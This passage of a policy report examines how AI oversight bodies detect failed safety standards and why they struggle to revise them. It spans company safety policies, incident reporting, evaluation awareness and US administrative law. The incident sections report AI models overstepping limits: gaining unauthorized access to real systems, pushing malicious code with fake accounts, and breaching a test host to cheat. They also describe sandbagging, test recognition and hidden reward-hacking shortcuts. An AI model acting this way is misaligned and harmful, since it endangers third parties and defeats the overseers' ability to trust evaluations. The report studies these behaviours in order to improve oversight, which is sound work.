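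Some of the changes are sensible corrections. A company that wrote its first test schedule in 2023 was guessing how quickly models would improve and how long testing would take, so it made sense to revise the schedule after learning more.

The timing of other changes is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2 about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Perhaps the company noticed the problem only when it had to apply the rule, as courts often do. But outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or the company weakened a standard it was about to fail to meet.

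The pause commitments are the most important example. Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 it replaced this promise with public safety goals and regular reports on risk. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

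The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors. The company could say that it had since learned how fast the race would go and how little governments would do. A critic could answer that a promise to pause is worth something only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. So it is unclear whether Anthropic corrected a mistake or abandoned a good rule. Courts face the same doubt when they overrule a precedent, but they have to hear both sides first and publish any dissent. Nobody had a formal opportunity to argue for keeping Anthropic's promise.

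OpenAI's clause about rivals is unusual because it specifies in advance an event that could lead to a revision. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards, and keep them more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than anything in the EU's review clause. But a competitor's behaviour triggers OpenAI's clause, which can only loosen the standard.

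### Beyond the EU and the United States

Most governments have no specialised body that could revise AI standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 144 bodies that had a role in governing AI at the end of July 2026. Nine were dedicated AI regulators, and four in five of the 144 had received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern.

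Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and similar documents, which a ministry can revise quickly but which nobody has to obey. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. An undefined term cannot go out of date the way a 10^25 threshold can, and old general duties may work well for new technology, as Dickinson argued about elevators. But a regulator applying a law written for something else has no particular reason to check whether it works for AI.

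Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI systems in these twenty jurisdictions have the power to act on what they find. An evaluator might discover that a common safety test no longer works and have no way to change the rule that relies on it. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to have their models evaluated. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned how people use an AI system as concerned what the system can do, so regulators will often have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

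The survey covered what the rules contain, not how often governments revise them, and it is a working paper whose dataset is still changing. But its findings on who oversees AI suggest a practical problem. A data protection or telecoms regulator that also handles AI would have to notice, while doing its main job, that its AI guidance had failed, and the companies best placed to point out the failure are the ones the guidance is supposed to restrain.

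## How would an AI oversight body learn that a standard has failed?

A developer that fails a safety test knows about it the same day, loses money while its model's release is delayed, and can afford lawyers. It will contest a standard that is too strict. If the standard is too lax, the developer passes and has no reason to complain, and the people its system later harms may never connect the harm with the test. An oversight body that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about standards that are too strict.

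### The missing complainant

People whom an AI system treats wrongly often don't know about the mistake, whereas a prosecutor who cannot appeal an acquittal at least knows about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend and that some US judges consult at sentencing. The company keeps its method secret, so defendants cannot inspect it or dispute the inputs, and they have no remedy beyond an ordinary appeal. Nobody systematically collects or investigates reports of errors. Journalists at ProPublica compared thousands of cases and found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, a disparity that a defendant could not have noticed from a single score.

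The program is simple, and it predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Outsiders could audit it if anyone required an audit, so the missing part is an institution that takes complaints. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. It keeps a database of injuries and malfunctions, and it can order a recall. That works partly because a hospital knows which device it used on which patient, whereas a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know which program read the application, or whether one did.

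A small example shows how contested decisions alone could loosen a standard. Suppose an oversight body tests 200 models a year. Their true danger is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and models at 50 or above should stay off the market. At each level of danger, the test overstates the danger of half the models by 8 points and understates that of the other half by 8 points. With a limit of 50, the body wrongly refuses 8 safe models a year and wrongly approves 8 dangerous ones.

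The developers of the 8 safe models appeal and win, but nobody appeals the approvals. The body takes each defeat as a sign that the limit is too strict and raises it by half a point.

| Year | Limit | Safe models refused | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 56 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 57 | 1 | 15 |

The body makes 16 mistakes every year, and the number of dangerous models it approves nearly doubles. But successful appeals fall from 8 to 1, so it appears to be improving. If the victims of wrong approvals had appealed as reliably as developers, the two groups' complaints would have cancelled out in the first year and the limit would have stayed at 50.

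A real body could grant an appeal without moving its limit, and developers are not always the louder side. Critics of drug regulators often describe the opposite bias, because deaths caused by a drug make headlines while deaths among patients waiting for a good one go unnoticed. A standard probably shifts to prevent whichever losses people can see. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian would push regulators towards stricter rules, but a hiring program that rejects good applicants without anyone noticing would not.

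### Signals that need no complaint

An oversight body can look for other error signals. None of them is reliable alone, and they fail in different ways.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Harm, or a near miss, that the standard should have prevented | Days to many months after the event | The count depends on how hard people look |
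| Every model scores at the top or bottom | A test that no longer tells models apart | With the next few models | All the models may really be safe, or the test may be broken |
| Evaluators disagree | A finding that depends on method or judgment | Once two evaluators have examined the same model | Nobody knows which side is wrong |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that a company knows about and has not disclosed | Possibly before release | Outsiders often cannot check the story |
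| Behavior differs after release | A test that predicts real use badly | Days to years | Early complaints may not be typical |

**Incidents.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which the company noticed only in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

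The fourth incident surfaced after about seven months, and partly because an outsider had asked for records. A legal deadline would not have helped. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the clock starts when the developer discovers it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught a problem of its own much sooner. In July 2026 it discovered that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. The model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

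AISI published a report on August 4 and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Correction took about two months from discovery. But unlike a regulator that relies on companies' reports, AISI had run the test itself and held all the records.

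Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will report more incidents than one that searches none. Even a careful search misses some incidents. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, and it treats the number it finds as a lower bound.

Scores bunched at the top or bottom can be a sign that a test has failed. When every model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot distinguish a safe model from a slightly less safe one. It then matters whether the models have improved or developers have trained them on the questions. If every model scores zero, the task may be too hard or broken. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.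 A model that gave up would have scored zero and looked harmless, even though the test was unsolvable.

Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities need particular care, because a low score on these tests is a pass. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when instructed to, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models doing so unprompted.

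Disagreement between evaluators can be a sign that a standard has failed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that it had not reached its early-warning threshold, which is AI speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

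Anthropic and METR arrived at nearly the same number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in a private version of the report, put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. An oversight body can learn almost nothing about danger from the gap between 1.97 and 2, but the gap does suggest that the standard is defective, because its threshold depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure precisely enough to say which side a company is on.

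As with a circuit split, the disagreement does not show who is right. Agreement can mislead too, since METR worked from Anthropic's own figures and would have shared any error in them. Evaluators can disagree only about a model they have both seen. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Nobody can know whether AISI would have found something that Anthropic missed.

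**Whistleblowers.** An employee who thinks a company has misjudged a risk is much like a dissenting judge, except that a court publishes the dissent, while the employee may have to risk a job and break a confidentiality agreement to be heard. SB 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. Such reports could reach an oversight body before a model is released, earlier than anything else in the table. They can help the body decide where to look, but the employee can be mistaken. A lack of reports is even weaker evidence, because employees may be too afraid to speak up.

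Monitoring an AI system's behavior after release is the most direct check on a test, because it compares what the test predicted with what happened. It is also the least developed check. In a March 2026 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that testing before release had become sophisticated, while monitoring after release lagged behind and lacked established methods and common terms.

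Complaints can still come quickly. A day after Google unveiled its Gemini 4 model with impressive scores, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model struggled in real use, which Google disputed. Such early complaints come from whoever tried the model first, on whatever they happened to try, so they can justify a proper comparison but not replace it.

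### When the test changes what it measures

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows the value of comparing test results with real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and cut the car's pollution during them, so the cars passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than in the laboratory.

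In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco explain how a measure can change the behavior it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that people who know how they will be judged work towards the measure and neglect the goal behind it. Schools teach to the test, and programmers whose bosses count lines of code write longer programs. Using a measure therefore makes it less informative than it was when it was chosen.

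AI adds two complications. First, developers train models by rewarding high scores, so a test can feed into the training of the next model without anybody intending to cheat. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard tests had ended up in GPT-4's training data, which made its results on them hard to interpret. Second, a model can recognize a test. Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that behaved differently during tests, but a model may learn to do this in training without any instruction.

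A finished model does not learn from a test unless its developer trains it further on the results. Adaptation to an evaluation therefore happens between one model and the next, not during the test, as Gasser and colleagues seem to suggest. An oversight body can slow this adaptation by keeping its questions secret, but secrecy does nothing about models that recognize tests in general.

They recommend that regulators and auditors regularly check whether each test still tracks the risk it was written for, and that major tests carry expiry dates. Warning signs include a sudden jump to perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and good scores that do not match results in use. They also want to rely less on fixed targets and more on procedures that settle who takes part in decisions, what counts as evidence of harm and who may raise the question. Such procedures would give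 the missing complainant a way to raise concerns. But companies can plan for a fixed target more easily than for a review panel's decisions, and a panel's judgment can also drift.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about the same weakness in tests but draws a different lesson. No one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and when a company reports good results, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence, because nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgment. These positions are more compatible than they seem, since a review panel that publishes its evidence gives outsiders a chance to notice when its judgment drifts.

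### Models that know about the test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives the broader result: several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

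A model can wonder whether it is in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to count the transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse. Without that estimate, a regulator knows that the scores are less trustworthy than they used to be but cannot adjust them.

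The dispute over Mythos 5 has the same problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The standard is working if the reason is training, but it has stopped working if the models are only better at spotting the test, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

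A failed test deserves more weight than a passed one because bad behavior is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. This weakens the excuse that it believed it was attacking imaginary people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

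Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct, such as shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

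An oversight body that counted only admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Google could see the unadmitted ones because it controlled the training run and had other ways of detecting shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Regulators could cause the same damage by setting a limit on admitted misconduct that developers then train their models to meet.

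### Evaluators inside the companies

Much of the evidence about failing standards sits in companies' private records. In late 2026 two developers began letting outsiders see more of it.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to know about as much about its systems as it does, without making sensitive information public. The company also thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

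Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported the first results, states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

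That is far better than a redaction nobody knows about. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgment, as Cotra feared, and METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An oversight body with only the published version could learn that the threshold was in doubt but could not work out a better one.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo had already begun a pilot there. Its researchers monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that evaluators inside a company test specific safety claims, such as that monitors cover every internal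 use of the company's AI agents and would detect a rogue one. An outsider could disprove such a claim, which is hard to do with a general assurance that risk is low.

The audit at the Board of Veterans' Appeals also had insiders with full access, and it improved almost nothing, apparently because the Board was grading itself. METR and Apollo have no stake in protecting the company's accuracy rate, but they depend on the company for access, which gives them some reason to soften their criticism if they hope to return next year. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Outsiders cannot repeat an assessment that relies on redacted data.

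Delays in publishing findings could matter as much as redactions. Anthropic released two successors to Claude Mythos 5 between July and mid-November 2026. At that pace, if an assessor's finding takes three months to publish, the developer may have already replaced the model it describes, and the replacement may have passed the same standard.

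## What stops an oversight body from changing its mind?

An oversight body may be unable to quickly replace a standard it knows has failed. In the United States, a company harmed by a new rule can usually ask a court to strike it down, and the agency must then show that it followed the required steps and had good reasons. These requirements protect people who planned around the old rule, but agencies can take years to meet them. Some bodies can change their policies too easily. The US labor board, for example, tends to change its policies whenever its majority changes.

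### Good reasons, not better ones

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied that test to an agency that had changed its mind. Federal regulators had been arguing since the 1960s about whether new cars must have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Over about sixty notices, the requirement had been "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again". The last reversal came in 1981, under President Ronald Reagan. Carmakers planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that such belts would save many lives.

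The Justices unanimously found a gap in this reasoning. If detachable belts did not work, the agency could have required airbags, and it had not considered doing so. The agency had to revisit its decision, and it issued a new version of the requirement in 1984.

Agencies and their opponents later disputed whether a change of policy needs a stronger justification than a new policy does. For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not punished broadcasters for a single swear word. In 2004 it decided that one could be enough, and it applied this policy to two awards shows at which celebrities had sworn. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. The Court held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not convince a court that the new policy is better than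 the old one. The agency may have to explain more if its new factual findings contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied on the old policy.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should also have to answer the question "Why did you change?" His test would be more useful to anyone trying to learn from a regulator's mistakes, because the regulator would have to explain what it had found out. Under the majority's test, new leaders can pass by weighing the same facts differently, without having learned anything.

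### What people had planned around

The duty to consider reliance has stopped at least one large reversal. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security began letting some immigrants without legal status who had arrived as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the department decided in 2017 to end the program, which it considered unlawful. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the decision by five votes to four. The department had not asked whether people had enrolled in degrees, started careers or bought homes because of the program. It could have concluded that these interests were weak, or that other reasons outweighed them, but it had to consider them. The Court also refused to look at a fuller explanation the department wrote nine months later, because an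 agency must defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

A 2025 Supreme Court case shows how far this protection goes. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. The FDA published guidance on what evidence it wanted and then refused applications for many flavored products. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo", as the law firm Wiggin and Dana recounts. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It said a court must first ask whether the agency changed its policy at all, and found the FDA's guidance so ambiguous and full of caveats that the refusals were consistent enough with it.

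Some of the companies had also counted on an earlier FDA statement that it would focus enforcement on a different type of device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will probably use its discretion is not a "serious reliance interest", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

These cases give regulators a reason to be vague. An agency that tells companies exactly which test their product must pass has to justify any later change to that test, while one that publishes hedged guidance can change its policy more freely. Vague guidance is much less useful to AI developers, who may spend months building safeguards to meet a particular test. Even someone who can show that the agency changed its policy must also show that it gave poor reasons, which is hard after *Fox*.

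### Rereading an old statute

Regulators sometimes want to reinterpret a statute because technology has changed. For forty years, American courts made this fairly easy. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the Clean Air Act phrase "stationary source", which could mean either a whole factory or each piece of equipment in it. The Environmental Protection Agency had switched from one reading to the other after Reagan took office. The Court held that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and it treated the switch as a normal part of the agency's work.

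The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), by six votes to three. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers the government required them to carry. The majority held that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, and that judges must find that meaning themselves. They can consider an agency's expertise but need not accept its conclusion.

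The rules for internet access show the difference this makes. A 1996 law regulates "telecommunications services" heavily and "information services" lightly, but it doesn't make clear which of these broadband is. In 2002 the FCC put cable internet in the lighter category, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. The FCC moved broadband to the heavier category in 2015 so that it could forbid providers to block or slow websites, moved it back in 2017, and switched again in 2024. Courts had accepted the 2015 and 2017 switches. But in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* and ruled that broadband belongs in the lighter category, and the 2024 rule never took effect.

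That ended a cycle that had more to do with elections than with anything the FCC had learned. It also means that if the FCC learns something new about broadband, it cannot act on it by reinterpreting the 1996 law. The FCC would need an act of Congress or a different court ruling.

Writers on technology disagree about how much *Loper Bright* matters. Brookings, a think tank, stresses that it replaces the judgment of expert agencies with that of non-expert judges, and quotes Justice Elena Kagan's complaint that the Court "gives itself exclusive power over every open issue". Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* points out that *Chevron* had been losing influence for a decade and the Supreme Court had not used it to decide a case since 2016. *The Supreme Court’s New New Deal*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group critical of regulation, notes that agencies kept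 their power to make rules and find facts. The Justices may not want to go much further. In October 2026 they heard a case about whether courts must still defer to the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines, and most seemed reluctant to change that practice, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Discussion of Loper Bright in Stinson Deference Case Highlights Justices’ Skepticism* (2026).

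Congress can still write a statute that lets an agency change its mind. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted that a statute may let an agency define a term or decide what is "appropriate". An AI law that required a regulator to update a computing threshold every year would leave the choice of threshold to the regulator. If the law covered "dangerous models" without specifying who decides which models are dangerous, judges would settle the meaning, and the regulator could not revise it when models changed.

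### Why agencies stop updating their rules

The ossification that Dickinson described comes from the steps a US agency must take to issue or amend a rule. Major rules normally have to pass a White House review as well, and the process takes years at some agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to finish a significant standard between 1981 and 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

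Fear of litigation can also change what an agency attempts. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, 1990) describes how the auto safety regulator largely stopped writing new safety rules after losing in court in the 1970s, and turned to ordering recalls, which courts rarely disturbed. A recall fixes a defect in one model of car, much as an appeals court fixes one case, but it does not set requirements for all new cars.

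Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about four decades of Department of the Interior rules and reported in 2012 that ossification was neither serious nor widespread, since the department issued many rules fairly quickly. But many of those rules were probably routine, and the rules that attract lawsuits are the ones that cost an industry a lot of money. A study of finished rules also leaves out revisions that an agency never began.

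### Leaving nothing to sue over

An agency in a hurry can avoid most of the steps that formal rulemaking requires. In a 2015 case about overtime pay for mortgage brokers, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency can reverse its published interpretation of a rule without asking for public comment. An agency can also pressure companies informally without changing any rules.

In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), the law professor J. Benton Heath argues that the June 2026 executive order on AI works this way. Courts would have immediately blocked a licensing system that the president imposed without a statute. The order asks for cooperation instead. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered", and developers and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Heath thinks leading companies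 may agree because the arrangement protects their position, while smaller ones would struggle to get in. The people who write the framework can change it without public comment, and a company that has volunteered has little to challenge in court.

So *State Farm* and *Regents* protect people best when a regulator works through formal rules, and the government can often avoid them. It can then correct a mistake quickly, without having to explain what the mistake was or consider the people who relied on the earlier arrangement.

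### Fifteen years in Luxembourg

The European Commission also has to give reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge them in the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. On complex technical questions, the judges usually ask only whether the Commission made an obvious error. A company can object that it relied on the Commission's earlier position only if the Commission gave it precise assurances. The Commission is therefore fairly free to change its mind. Outsiders have more trouble challenging a decision that is not addressed to them, because they must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, which few people harmed by an AI system could do.

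Even so, judges can take a very long time. In May 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that discouraged them from buying from its rival AMD. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but in 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had not properly examined Intel's objections to the Commission's economic analysis. The General Court then found the analysis flawed and annulled the fine in January 2022. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024, more than fifteen years after the original decision. Google's challenge to its June 2017 fine over its treatment of rival shopping services took just over seven years and failed in September 2024.

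A Commission decision stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it, so litigation delays the Commission less than it delays a US agency whose rule a court has blocked. But litigation can leave people unsure for years whether the Commission's method was sound. The Commission spent those fifteen years defending calculations it had made before 2009.

Some disputes under the EU's AI Act may never need to go that far. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, if the developer has new reasons. The judges also have full power to change fines under the Act.

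### A board that keeps reversing itself

The National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and hears complaints about unfair labor practices, has five members. They serve staggered five-year terms, and by custom three come from the president's party. The Board can write rules, but it makes most of its policy by deciding cases, so a new majority that wants to change a policy only has to wait for a suitable case.

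| Question | The Board's answers |
|---|---|
| Can a seriously misleading campaign statement invalidate a union election? | Yes in 1962, no in 1977, yes in 1978, no in 1982 |
| Can a worker without a union bring a coworker to a disciplinary interview? | Yes in 1982, no in 1985, yes in 2000, no in 2004 |
| Are graduate teaching assistants at private universities employees who can unionize? | Yes in 2000, no in 2004, yes in 2016 |
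| Can workers use their employer's email system to organize? | No in 2007, yes in 2014, no in 2019 |

The Coalition for a Democratic Workplace, an employers' group, counted 91 decisions in which the Board overturned precedent under President Barack Obama. Those precedents had stood for a combined 4,500 years or more. The Supreme Court has overturned fewer than three times that many of its own rulings in its whole history. The comparison is unfair to the Board, which decides hundreds of cases a year, and an employers' group had reason to count generously. But the table covers both Republican and Democratic majorities.

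Members wrote reasons for each of these reversals, and usually a dissent, so the Board met the duty that *Fox* imposes. But it is hard to find new information behind most of them. For example, no new evidence in 1978 showed that voters had become easier to mislead since 1977. Most of the reversals therefore did not correct mistakes, as this report defines them.

The swings also deprive the Board of cases. In early 2018, after President Trump's appointees had taken control, graduate unions at several universities, including Yale and the University of Chicago, withdrew their petitions for recognition because they feared the new majority would use them to overturn the 2016 decision. If people expect a body to change its answer for political reasons, they will stop bringing it the disputes that could show where its rules are failing.

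### The end of protection from dismissal

At many US agencies, the law slowed such swings by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

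In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his lost pay. The Supreme Court had held in 1926 that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it ruled unanimously that this decision did not apply to FTC commissioners. It reasoned that their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and that they exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress later created many more agencies of this kind.

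The Court then narrowed the rule. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it struck down the removal protection of the single director who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2021 it did the same for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) recounts. Both times it left *Humphrey's Executor* in place.

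In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because the 1935 precedent bound them. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that all of this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it designed dozens of agencies. Roberts replied that Congress cannot gain a right to another branch's power by using it for a long time.

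Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and pointed to about 140 years of practice, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result, writing that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also noted that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take that power back.

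The Court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. President Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority found that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents did not control. It also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and the majority's answer relies on a history that no AI regulator could claim.

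### What is left for an AI regulator

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that such an independent agency is no longer an option after the ruling. Congress could still create a commission to license AI models, but the president could probably fire its members over any decision, including one to keep a standard that a favored company disliked.

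Lawyers disagree about how much will change. Gibson Dunn (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, expects policy to swing more between administrations, while MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects a fairly minor increase in presidential power. The labor board's history gives some support to both views. Legal protection for its members did not stop its policy from swinging widely for decades. But a new president used to have to wait for members' terms to expire, sometimes for a year or more, and can now probably replace a majority as soon as the Senate confirms successors.

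The ruling does leave one opening. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and he distinguished investigating and reporting from enforcing the law. A body that tested AI models and published the results for Congress might keep its independence if it could not forbid a release. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, recommends a similar division, in which accredited private testers measure the risks and elected officials decide what to do about them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such testers. The plan's obvious weakness is that officials could ignore the measurements.

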